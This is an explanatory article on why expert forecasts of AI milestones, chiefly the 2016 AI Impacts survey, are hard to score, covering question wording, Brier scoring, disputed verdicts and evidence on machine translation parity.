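# Why forecasts that AI will beat humans at a task are hard to score

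## What did researchers predict AI would do better than people, and by when?

Predictions about artificial intelligence often give a year by which a machine will do some task as well as a person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys, the first from 1972, that asked when machines would match people at almost everything. The group forecasts in those surveys are all for dates after 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

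Narrower predictions can be checked sooner. If researchers say in 2016 that AI will probably translate as well as an amateur by 2024, anyone can check in 2024. Forecasters call a stated level of AI performance on a task a milestone, and the decision about whether AI has reached it is the milestone's resolution. Resolving milestones is still not routine, even though a number of these dates have passed. Careful people have looked at much the same evidence and reached different conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from how the original questions were worded.

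### The 2016 survey

The most widely discussed dated milestones come from a survey conducted in May and June 2016. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ran it with three colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied, most of whom worked in universities. The respondents knew the technology well, but they had not been chosen for their skill at forecasting.

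The questionnaire covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists six of the resulting dates in its abstract, and newspapers and later papers tend to repeat those six. Each date is the year by which the respondents as a group gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. "Translation by 2024" meant even odds of arrival by 2024, and it could come much earlier or later. For 20 of the 32 tasks, the group's 50% date was within ten years.

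The table lists the six headline dates and two mathematical milestones from the same survey alongside the median raw answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The last two columns come from different halves of the sample.

| Milestone | Type of question | Combined 50% date | Median years to a 50% chance | Median chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual | Task | 2024 | 7 | 50% |
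| Write a high-grade high-school history essay | Task | 2026 | 7 | 25% |
| Truck driver | Occupation | 2027 | 10 | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | Occupation | 2031 | 13.5 | 30% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | Task | 2049 | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Task | about 2050 | 35 | 5% |
| Surgeon | Occupation | 2053 | 30 | 5% |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | Task | about 2060 | 50 | 5% |

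AI Impacts warns against reading the dates as a single ranking of difficulty, because the tasks and the occupations come from separate sets of questions, and people seem to answer the two kinds differently. The same survey's forecasts for "all tasks" and "all jobs" are more than sixty years apart. Even without that effect, a whole job should have a later date than a task with a similar name, since a mathematician, for example, does more than prove theorems.

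### How three answers became one date

Each respondent who reached the task questions saw four of the 32 tasks, drawn at random, so any one task rests on somewhere between 24 and 52 people. For each task a respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a year. Half the sample got the fixed-probabilities version: in how many years will there be a 10% chance that AI can do this, a 50% chance, a 90% chance? The other half got the fixed-years version: how likely is it within 10 years, within 20, within 50? (The 2017 paper gives the middle figure as 25, but the questionnaire has 20.)

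Logically, the two versions both ask for three points on the same curve of probability rising over time, but people answered them differently. For the history essay, people who had to name a year for even odds said seven years, which is 2023, while those who had to name a probability said 25% by 2026 and reached 50% only at 2036. Almost every question showed a gap in this direction. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both.

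To do that they first turned each person's three points into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, a flexible shape with two parameters, and chose the parameters that brought the curve closest to the three points by least squares. Call the curve for person $j$ $F_j(t)$: the probability that person gives to the task being possible by time $t$. The group forecast is the plain average of everyone's curves,

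$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j(t),$$

and the headline date is the point where $\bar F(t)$ crosses 50%. For the essay that came out at 9.6 years, hence "by 2026", a date that neither half of the sample had as its own median.

The method uses a gamma curve, which always rises to 100% eventually, so the result could not reflect a respondent's view that AI might never be able to do a task.

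The method used to combine answers can also shift a forecast by about a decade. Zhang and colleagues recombined the 2016 answers by taking the median of the gamma parameters across people, whereas the original paper had averaged the curves. This moved the bestseller forecast from 2049 to 2059, and the forecast for beating professional testers at all Atari games from around the start of 2025 to late 2033. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the individual curves and merging them both require judgment. A headline year from this survey is best read as one reasonable summary of widely scattered opinions.

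Forecasts varied widely with the region where respondents took their first degree. Respondents who studied in Asia gave even odds that retail sales would be automated within 10 years, by 2026, while those who studied in North America gave even odds for 20 years, by 2036. The published date of 2031 falls between the two.

### Feasible, achieved, in use

The word "feasible" has caused the most trouble since. Respondents were forecasting when a task would become feasible for AI, not when AI would do it. The questionnaire defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs in the world "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

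Laundry folding shows how much the possible readings differ. The milestone is to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". It becomes feasible once a rich lab could have such a robot working within twelve months, even if no lab tries. It has happened once somebody builds a robot that matches the employee. Deployment comes when shops use the robots to fold shirts as part of their real work, with real customers and costs. If wages are low and robots are expensive, that may take many more years or never happen.

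These can arrive close together, but they don't have to. Feasibility is also hard to score. A public demonstration shows that AI can do the task, but the lack of one leaves the question mostly open, because the labs may not have tried. If a skeptic points out that nobody has done it, a defender of the forecast can always reply that somebody could have.

The occupation questions used a different standard. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* counts a job as fully automatable once machines working without human help can do it "better and more cheaply" than the people now paid to do it. Respondents were told to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The instructions ended with "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a job can count even if no employer has bought the machine.

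The questionnaire then lists four job titles with three blanks for each, but gives no test for checking the forecasts. Someone checking the retail forecast would have to decide for themselves whether "retail salesperson" covers a car showroom as well as a shoe shop, whether "better" means higher sales or happier customers, and which country's wages to use for "more cheaply", since wages differ enormously between countries. The question lacks an operational definition, which is a statement of what an observer would see or measure if the claim were true.

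### The later rounds

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated the exercise in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and based their forecasts on 296 responses. They kept 18 of the 2016 milestones and added four, partly because the new ones would have clear rules for deciding whether they had happened. They also changed the question to ask when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", so that judges could later look for a specific event.

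Even with the new wording, a comparison with 2016 can show that opinion shifted toward faster progress. A task can't be achieved before it is feasible, so opinion must have shifted that way if the date forecast in 2019 for achieving a task is earlier than the date forecast in 2016 for its being feasible. A later date might reflect pessimism, or just the expected delay between being able to do a thing and doing it. Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones, by about 12 years for publishable theorems, 25 for the bestseller and 29 for the Putnam contest.

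AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778 from six publication venues. Both rounds returned to asking when tasks would be "feasible". They kept the 2016 tasks, including any that the organizers thought AI had already managed, with only minor wording changes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the predicted dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, with an average shift of one year.

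Of the 18 tasks that the paper compares with the first survey, in 2016, 15 had later predicted dates, as did truck driving, retail sales and surgery, even though AI had improved quickly in the seven years between. Researchers may have become more pessimistic about some tasks, but part of the shift may come from the way the question was asked. The 2016 group expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019 and to fold laundry by about 2022. Respondents in October 2023 had to say how many more years a task would take, so the earliest date they could give was about the date of the survey, whatever they believed.

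A fourth round of the survey took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, lists the results as "coming soon". In April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still quoted the 2023 figure for human-level AI.

### What it takes to settle a forecast

To agree on whether a milestone has been met, judges need resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance that specify what evidence counts and who decides. The 2016 survey described tasks, some in detail, but included no such criteria. That was reasonable for a 12-minute questionnaire meant to collect opinions, and became a problem only when people wanted to grade the answers.

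Forecasters can make a question more precise by tying it to a benchmark, a set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its standing panel of AI experts. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. Anyone can see that the experts underestimated the pace of progress, and roughly by how much. The comparison is still imperfect, because the benchmark's problems change over time and a later set might be harder.

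A claim that AI is better than people also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. The 2016 items compare AI with people as different as the median shop employee, the fastest runners, professional game testers and "a typical human", but the questionnaire doesn't give measured performance for most of them. The caption to the 2017 paper's timeline describes every milestone as expert or professional performance, even though the translation item requires only the standard of a bilingual person with no skill at translating.

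Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political forecasts over two decades, uses a check called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it at once, without asking what the author meant.

A clairvoyant who could read every future *New York Times* list still might not be able to score the bestseller item, because it asks for a book "good enough" to get there. A good enough book might never find a publisher, and a poor one might sell because of the novelty of its author. The word "feasible" extends the difficulty to every task in the survey, since a clairvoyant sees what happens, not what a well-funded lab could have done in a year but didn't. The 2019 wording is better in this respect because a clairvoyant could check for publication, although they would still need to know how good "about as good as" has to be.

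The survey closed on June 28, 2016, so the first of the fixed-years dates, ten years later, passed in mid-2026. The median answers gave a 90% chance that beating the best Angry Birds players would be feasible by then, 70% for winning the World Series of Poker, 55% for the laundry, and 5% for the publishable theorems. Scoring these forecasts requires deciding whether each task was feasible by that date.

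## What happened when people tried to score the 2016 forecasts?

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), Patrick Levermore of the research organization Rethink Priorities scored the survey's forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks. He judged that AI had met 10 of the milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. In the corrected version of the post, he gave the respondents a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that they had done a fairly good job.

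Readers mostly accepted that conclusion but argued about individual milestones. Some of those arguments affect the score a lot and others not at all, which has more to do with Levermore's method than with AI.

### From "feasible" to "publicly done"

Nobody outside the labs can observe whether a task is feasible in the survey's sense, so Levermore instead asked whether anyone had publicly shown an AI system doing the task by February 2023.

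That was about six and a half years after the survey. The definition of "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to build the system, so he subtracted a year and compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years out. If a task was feasible at that point and a lab had started on it right away, the result should have been public by the time he looked.

Levermore says his count of 10 is probably conservative, because a lab might not have started work on a task, or might have succeeded without announcing it.

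Levermore used only the answers from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, who named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The median answers rarely fell exactly at five and a half years, so he had no direct forecast for that point. For the high-school history essay, the three medians were 2, 7 and 15 years, which puts the chance at five and a half years somewhere between 10% and 50%. He rounded down to the last point already passed, so the essay counted as a 10% forecast. Four tasks had not reached even their 10% date, and he rounded those up to 10%.

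Levermore reached the estimate of about 9 expected successes by looking at each task's three dates and guessing a more likely value than the rounded figure, such as 15% or 30%. The rounded figures add up to 6.8 expected successes, so if we use them, AI progress looks rather faster than the respondents expected.

### Where the 0.21 comes from

The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if AI met the milestone and 0 if it did not:

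$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Anyone can rebuild the result from the table in Levermore's post. After rounding, 24 of the tasks have a forecast of 10%, seven have 50%, and one, winning the World Series of Poker, has 90%. Six of the 24 tasks in the 10% group happened, and each adds $(1-0.1)^2=0.81$. The other 18 add 0.01 each, and so does poker, which Levermore counts as met. The seven 50% tasks add 0.25 each whether they happened or not. So

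$$B=\frac{6(0.81)+7(0.25)+19(0.01)}{32}=\frac{6.80}{32}\approx 0.21$$

Over 70% of that total comes from six tasks: generating video from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing Python code, explaining game moves, and two kinds of question answering. If a judge changes the verdict on a task that was given a 10% probability, the score moves by $0.80/32=0.025$. Changing the verdict on a task given 50% does not affect the score.

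Because most of the forecasts are at 10%, a judge who credits AI with little will usually make the respondents look better than a generous judge will.

"Fairly good" may be a generous description of a score of 0.21. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored 0.22 on a set of his own predictions for 2017 and called that "slightly better than chance but not great" in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the questions were different. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21.

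Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks and got a score of 0.31, which suggests that the respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first. But he shuffled only once. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the respondents' real advantage is smaller than his result suggests.

He also tried shifting all the dates. Making every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and making every forecast earlier by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. This suggests that the respondents were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic overall. The margin may again be smaller than reported, because applying his rounding rule to the published medians gives about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones.

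The rounding itself has little effect on the total. Drawing straight lines between each task's three points and reading off the chance at five and a half years gives about 0.22.

### The verdicts people disputed

The table lists the most disputed milestones, along with poker, which was disputed less but is open to the same kind of doubt.

| Milestone | Forecast used | Levermore's verdict | Change in score if reversed |
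|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 10% | Unmet | +0.025 |
| Transcribe speech like a typical human | 10% | Met | −0.025 |
| High-grade history essay | 10% | Unmet | +0.025 |
| Explain a machine's game moves | 10% | Met | −0.025 |
| Write simple Python code | 10% | Met | −0.025 |
| Learn to sort long lists | 50% | Met | 0 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 50% | Unmet | 0 |
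| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10% | Unmet | +0.025 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 50% | Unmet | 0 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 90% | Met | +0.025 |

A judge who took the strict view of all six 10% tasks in the table would arrive at 0.14, and one who took the generous view would arrive at 0.29. That spread is wider than the one Levermore got by moving every date in the survey.

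The blogger Scott Alexander was preparing his own article on the survey when the post appeared, and he replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, which collects his posts in *All of Scott Alexander's Comments + Replies*. He reported much the same main finding but differed on a few verdicts. He had counted translation as met, after some quick tests of ChatGPT, and transcription as unmet, whereas Levermore had reached the opposite verdict on both.

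Neither of them had much evidence about translation. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they could translate a web page better than AI, and he knew of an organization that still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese.

Alexander and Levermore disagreed about transcription partly because Alexander misremembered the task. He thought AI had to match the best human transcribers, but the survey asks only that it match "a typical human", though with varied accents and in a noisy room. Levermore relied on OpenAI's report that its Whisper model came close to professionals. Another commenter, Lorenzo Buonanno, tried Whisper himself and thought it probably beat a typical person on clear recordings. It did worse on the noisy sample he found, and he would have marked the task unmet. Alexander then accepted all of Levermore's verdicts, though he was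 least sure of the one on translation.

If Alexander had kept his original pair, the score would still have been 0.21, because translation and transcription were both in the 10% group and swapping one for the other leaves six successes there. The scores tie only because the probabilities were rounded. Drawing straight lines between the medians gives translation a 35% chance and transcription 14%, and with those figures his original pair would have improved the respondents' score from about 0.22 to about 0.20.

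The survey required a history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Levermore's post was surprised to see this marked unmet, given what teachers were reporting about ChatGPT. Levermore answered that he could find no high-scoring essay written wholly by ChatGPT, and pointed to a teacher who had given two such essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A commenter named Zoe then asked ChatGPT for 1,200 words on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's own example, and sent the result to a friend who taught history. The friend gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for a British student aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade.

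Levermore later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot met the standard, but he kept his verdict because the chatbot came out after his cutoff. He calculated that counting it would have raised the score from 0.21 to 0.24. He thought that GPT-4, released soon afterward, also met the standard. The disagreement covers only a few months of product releases.

The dispute over explaining game moves was the one that changed the published result. The task is to explain a machine's choice of moves, in any computer game that machines play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Levermore first marked it unmet. Alexander disagreed, citing a Meta system that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, and a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT explained its moves until it began making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble against ChatGPT and found its explanations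 good. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57, a game-playing system from the AI lab DeepMind, play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge for ten seconds, and ChatGPT clearly described what the system was supposedly doing. He changed the verdict to met.

The evidence is thin for a milestone about "any computer game", and it is unclear how much a fluent description of imagined moves shows about the ability to explain real ones. But the survey's criterion was how an explanation feels to a layman, so an explanation might pass even if it is wrong about why the machine made its moves.

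In the same edit, Levermore changed his verdict on StarCraft from met to unmet, so the count stayed at 10 while the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The forecast for StarCraft was 50%, which gets the same Brier score whether or not the task is met, so the whole increase came from the explanations.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected to the two programming milestones, sorting and Python, because the survey specified how the system had to succeed. The sorting task required a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any it had trained on, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore's evidence was a paper on an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ routine. Speed isn't really what the task is about, but Stein-Perlman deferred to Levermore on sorting.

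Stein-Perlman and Levermore did not settle whether OpenAI's Codex had met the Python milestone. In the survey's description, the system "is given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a common sorting method. Codex could write quicksort in 2021, but it had learned from a mass of public code that included quicksort programs. Stein-Perlman thought that this ruled it out. Levermore read "given" as covering only what the system receives when someone sets it the task. He pointed out that the AI in the StarCraft milestone is also "given" a video of the screen, and nobody takes that to mean it can't have practiced beforehand.

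Levermore's reading seems more natural to someone who knows today's language models. But Stein-Perlman's may have been closer to what respondents had in mind in 2016, when researchers were training small networks on single algorithms.

**StarCraft.** This milestone requires an AI to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, working from a video of the screen. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which professionals make hundreds of actions a minute. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, in a series that ended 10–1. Scientific American quoted Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, who had not expected AI "to essentially be superhuman in this domain so quickly".

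The first complaint was about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind had limited the program, and it averaged 280 actions a minute against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the gaming site TL.net. But averages can hide bursts. The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* summarizes an analysis that found five-second stretches at more than 1,000 actions a minute, and moments above 1,500. The fastest humans can't sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* examines both speed and how differently the program and a human see the game, and predicts similar trouble with future comparisons.

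Alexander raised a different objection, which was that a later version of AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Levermore decided that "the best" should mean the very best and changed the milestone to unmet, noting that the program had won only about two-thirds of its games against the top player Serral, even though Serral played under heavy restrictions.

A commenter called Meefburger thought either verdict was reasonable. AlphaStar did not work from screen pixels and did not beat the best players most of the time. But DeepMind had deliberately slowed it down, and Meefburger saw no reason why an unrestricted version would lose, or why a lab couldn't train an image classifier to read the screen. So the milestone might well have been feasible, in the survey's sense, even though nobody had achieved it. The survey has no rule on whether an AI may win by clicking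 faster than a human can.

One Atari milestone in the 2016 survey was to outperform professional game testers "on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". In 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Katja Grace, who ran the survey, examined whether this met the milestone. The baseline for at least 49 of the games came from professional testers, and the system seemed to use no special knowledge of any game. However, hundreds of Atari games exist, and the milestone required "all" of them. But the researchers who built the benchmark had picked 50 of its games at random from a longer list, so a system that could play those could probably learn the rest. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. The median respondent had given only a 10% chance that it would be feasible by 2021, so in her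 view the milestone had arrived early.

Three years later Levermore marked it unmet. Both verdicts can be right, because Grace was asking what a lab could do within a year, while Levermore was asking what a lab had publicly done.

In the video game Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The milestone is for an AI to beat the best humans on levels it has not seen, which was already the goal of an annual research competition. The survey respondents thought this would be among the easiest tasks, and gave it a 50% chance of happening within four years and a 90% chance within six. As of 2023, no AI had done it.

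Levermore thought the likely explanation was that no major lab had seriously tried. One commenter joked that a researcher at a serious company who solved Angry Birds might lose their job for wasting time. But the competition's website cited the survey as a reason for entrants to do better, so the forecast may have encouraged a little of the effort it was meant to predict.

A reader suggested that requiring a public result in cases like this made the forecasts look worse than they were. For Angry Birds, the requirement doesn't change the Brier score, because the 90% date fell just after Levermore's cutoff and the forecast was scored as 50%, which gets the same score whether or not the task was achieved. For a task such as the full set of Atari games, with a forecast of 10%, the requirement can make the forecast look better than it was, because respondents get credit for wrongly doubting a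 task that was feasible but that nobody demonstrated.

### Which forecast gets the score?

Even when it is settled whether AI has done each task, a scorer still has to choose between the two halves of the sample, which were asked the question differently. For composing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the people asked to name a year gave AI a 50% chance of doing it within ten years, while the people asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

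If a scorer checks that milestone at exactly ten years, the 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total before averaging, whatever happens. The 27.5% forecast adds 0.53 if AI has written such a song and 0.08 if it hasn't. The same survey's respondents can therefore seem undecided about this task or fairly skeptical.

AI Impacts wrote that people consistently give later forecasts when asked for a probability. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that five followed this pattern, three showed no difference and two showed the opposite. If the pattern holds across most of the 32 tasks, as AI Impacts found, scoring the other half of the sample would have made the experts look more cautious.

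Grace and colleagues published a third set of forecasts in their paper, the combined dates. The 50% date was 3 years for Angry Birds, where Levermore used 4; 7.8 years for transcription, where he used 10; and 11.4 years for the Top 40 song, where he used 10. The 0.21 is therefore based on different numbers from the survey's published headline dates.

### The people who forecast the past

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published later in 2023 in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared forecast dates with actual dates and did not calculate a Brier score. By his count, the 2016 respondents were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and he called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He dated the history essay milestone to 2023, the year by which they had given it even odds. The only milestone he found that had missed its 90% date was Angry Birds, which the respondents had given about even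 odds of arriving by Levermore's earlier cutoff.

Alexander then looked at the dates the 2022 respondents gave for tasks that AI had apparently already done. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, including a former World Series of Poker champion. The median respondent in 2022 predicted that AI would not play well enough to win the World Series until 2027. The median prediction was 2025 for both sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple Python code, which Alexander dates to 2021.

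These may have been unfair trick questions, because a respondent who sees a finished task on a list of future ones may assume they have misunderstood it. A few people did answer "zero years", but most would hesitate to. To check, Alexander looked at five milestones that were still open when people answered. He and the other judges credited ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, with reaching all five. Respondents had predicted that these milestones would take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Across all the tasks, he found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which people expected AI to succeed and the order in which it did.

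His explanation is that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of forecasting a date. They chose about three years for a task that seems easy, five to ten for a medium one, and fifty for a hard one. People in 2016 and 2022 would then give similar numbers, and whichever group happened to answer at the right time would look accurate. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if every answer had stayed the same number of years away, and not at all if respondents had stuck to the same dates.

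This seriously challenges the reassuring reading of the 0.21 score, since the 2016 group may have done well partly by luck. But the evidence is more mixed than the article suggests. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that the forecast dates for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, which does not fit the idea that people place milestones the same comfortable number of years away each time.

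Whether some of the 2022 group's forecasts were mistakes also depends on the disputed verdicts. Anyone who read the Python task as Stein-Perlman did could reasonably have placed it in the future. Even the poker verdict can be questioned, because Pluribus played six-player Texas hold'em, while the World Series includes other kinds of poker and its main event seats more people at a table. Alexander's five ChatGPT successes appear to include learning to sort long lists. Levermore had relied on a quite different program for that task, and Stein-Perlman holds that language models don't count for the sorting milestones.

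Alexander's tables are inconsistent. The table for the 2016 survey marks transcription as done in 2022 and new-angle video as done in 2021, but the table for the 2022 survey marks both as still open.

The forecasting errors on question-answering tasks are harder to excuse. The 2022 respondents thought AI was ten years away from giving good answers to questions with no definite answer, such as what causes the demographic transition, but within months millions of people were getting such answers from ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to treat one respectable score as proof that researchers can forecast their own field, though it doesn't show that the 2016 forecasts were worthless.

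### Scoring the survey again in 2026

Levermore wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his scoring in about a year, but the published copies still have the verdicts from February 2023, and nobody seems to have published a full rescoring in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has focused on newer questions. For example, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, scores a survey from 2025.

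A new attempt at scoring would have far more forecast dates to check. On the medians Levermore used, 28 of the 32 tasks had reached their 50% date by mid-2026, and nine of those had also reached their 90% date. But his rounding would put 19 tasks at exactly 50%, and each would add 0.25 to the score regardless of what AI had done, so only 13 verdicts could affect the result. Three of the 13 would be Angry Birds, StarCraft and the Atari task with twenty minutes of practice, which are all now at 90%. AI had not met any of them in 2023, and labs have had little commercial reason to go back to them.

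The other half of the sample would be more useful, because those respondents gave a probability for exactly ten years out, which a scorer could use without rounding. Judging whether each task had become feasible would still be as hard as before. A scorer who followed Levermore in allowing the labs a year to build what was feasible in June 2026 could not begin until the middle of 2027.

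## Has AI become better than people at translation?

In 2016, 42 of the survey's respondents forecast when AI would translate "about as good as" a person who is fluent in both languages but "unskilled at translation". AI would have to reach this level "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Grace and colleagues labeled the item "Translate (vs. amateur human)". The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of success by 2024.

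The paper's abstract describes the same forecast as a prediction that AI would "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024. This wording changes matching an amateur to outperforming humans in general, and it drops the limits to most texts and most popular languages. The caption to the paper's timeline uses a still higher standard, "expert/professional performance". People who ask whether the translation forecast came true may therefore have any of three standards in mind, though respondents gave the 2024 date only for matching an amateur.

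The survey also included two harder translation tasks that the abstract leaves out. One was to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single document written in both that language and a known one. The combined forecast for this task was about 2033. The other was to learn to translate speech in a new language only from subtitled films, which was forecast for about 2026.

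The scorers who reached opposite verdicts in 2023 on the item comparing AI with amateur translators relied on a few friends and some quick tests of ChatGPT. Much better evidence exists, but nearly all of it compares machines with professional translators.

### The 2018 parity claim

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators do. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the system's output and their ratings of human translations of the same text. Parity therefore means only that the test did not find a difference, and a test with careless raters or too few ratings will often miss a real one.

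The team used about 2,000 sentences from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual conference where research groups and companies test their translation systems on the same texts. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The best Microsoft systems scored about the same as professional translations the company had ordered, and significantly higher than translations by non-professionals recruited online.

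Two groups of researchers re-examined the claim within months, using the translations that Microsoft had released. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the human and the machine version. Some judged adequacy (how well the English conveys the Chinese), and others judged fluency from the English alone. They saw either single sentences or whole articles.

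| What raters judged | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The machine's lead on the adequacy of single sentences was small enough to be chance. The human lead in the other three rows was statistically significant. So the professional raters' judgments of adequacy were consistent with Microsoft's result when they saw single sentences, but not when they could read the whole article. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same organization three different names in one story, or misidentify who "she" refers to, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice these errors.

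*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) examined where the Chinese sentences had come from. About half were translations of English news stories, so the system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to follow the structure of its original language, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Raters significantly preferred the human translations of sentences originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference between human and machine translations of those originally written in English.

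They also compared professional translators with other bilingual raters. The professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine translations, and they agreed with each other more. Their agreement was still low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.13 for the other raters.

Members of both groups joined other researchers to write *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They recommended that anyone testing for parity should:

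- use professional translators as raters
- show them whole documents
- rate fluency as well as adequacy
- use texts originally in the source language
- avoid heavy editing of the human translations for fluency, because it can make them less accurate and so easier for a machine to match.

Microsoft also compared its system with non-professional translators, which is the comparison closest to the survey's item, but neither re-evaluation tested it. This comparison also relied on crowd raters judging isolated sentences, and it covered only one language pair and one type of text. It is still some evidence that AI had passed amateurs at one translation task six years before the forecast date.

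### How people grade translations now

Researchers mostly use three methods to evaluate translations. In pairwise comparison, as in the table above, a rater picks the better of two translations. This method is good at detecting small differences but doesn't show whether either translation is good. In direct assessment, the method Microsoft used, a rater scores each translation, usually out of 100, but one rater may give a 70 to a translation that another would give an 85.

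For error annotation, the usual scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A professional marks each stretch of text that contains an error, picks a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels the error major or minor. The rater gives no overall score. Instead a formula adds up a penalty $w$ for each error $e$, which depends on its severity $s_e$ and category $c_e$:

$$\text{MQM} = -\sum_{e} w(s_e, c_e)$$

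The usual weighting gives most minor errors 1 penalty point and most major ones 5, so a perfect translation scores 0. Freitag and colleagues at Google introduced this weighting in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), for which professionals regraded the output of systems from WMT's 2020 round. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, while crowd workers had originally rated some systems' translations as highly as the human ones or higher.

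WMT now mostly uses a cheaper hybrid, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as major or minor but don't classify them by type, then give a score out of 100 with those errors in view.

Raters still disagree about how good a translation is. *Hy-MT3*, a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), describes a test in which ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. On a typical translation, their scores had a standard deviation of almost 16 points out of 100. English translation experts then revised the scores to make a reference standard. The annotators agreed with this standard on which of two translations was better only 55% of the time on average, even though it was built from their own scores. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports that agreement was low under both MQM and ESA and varied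 with the language pair and the type of text.

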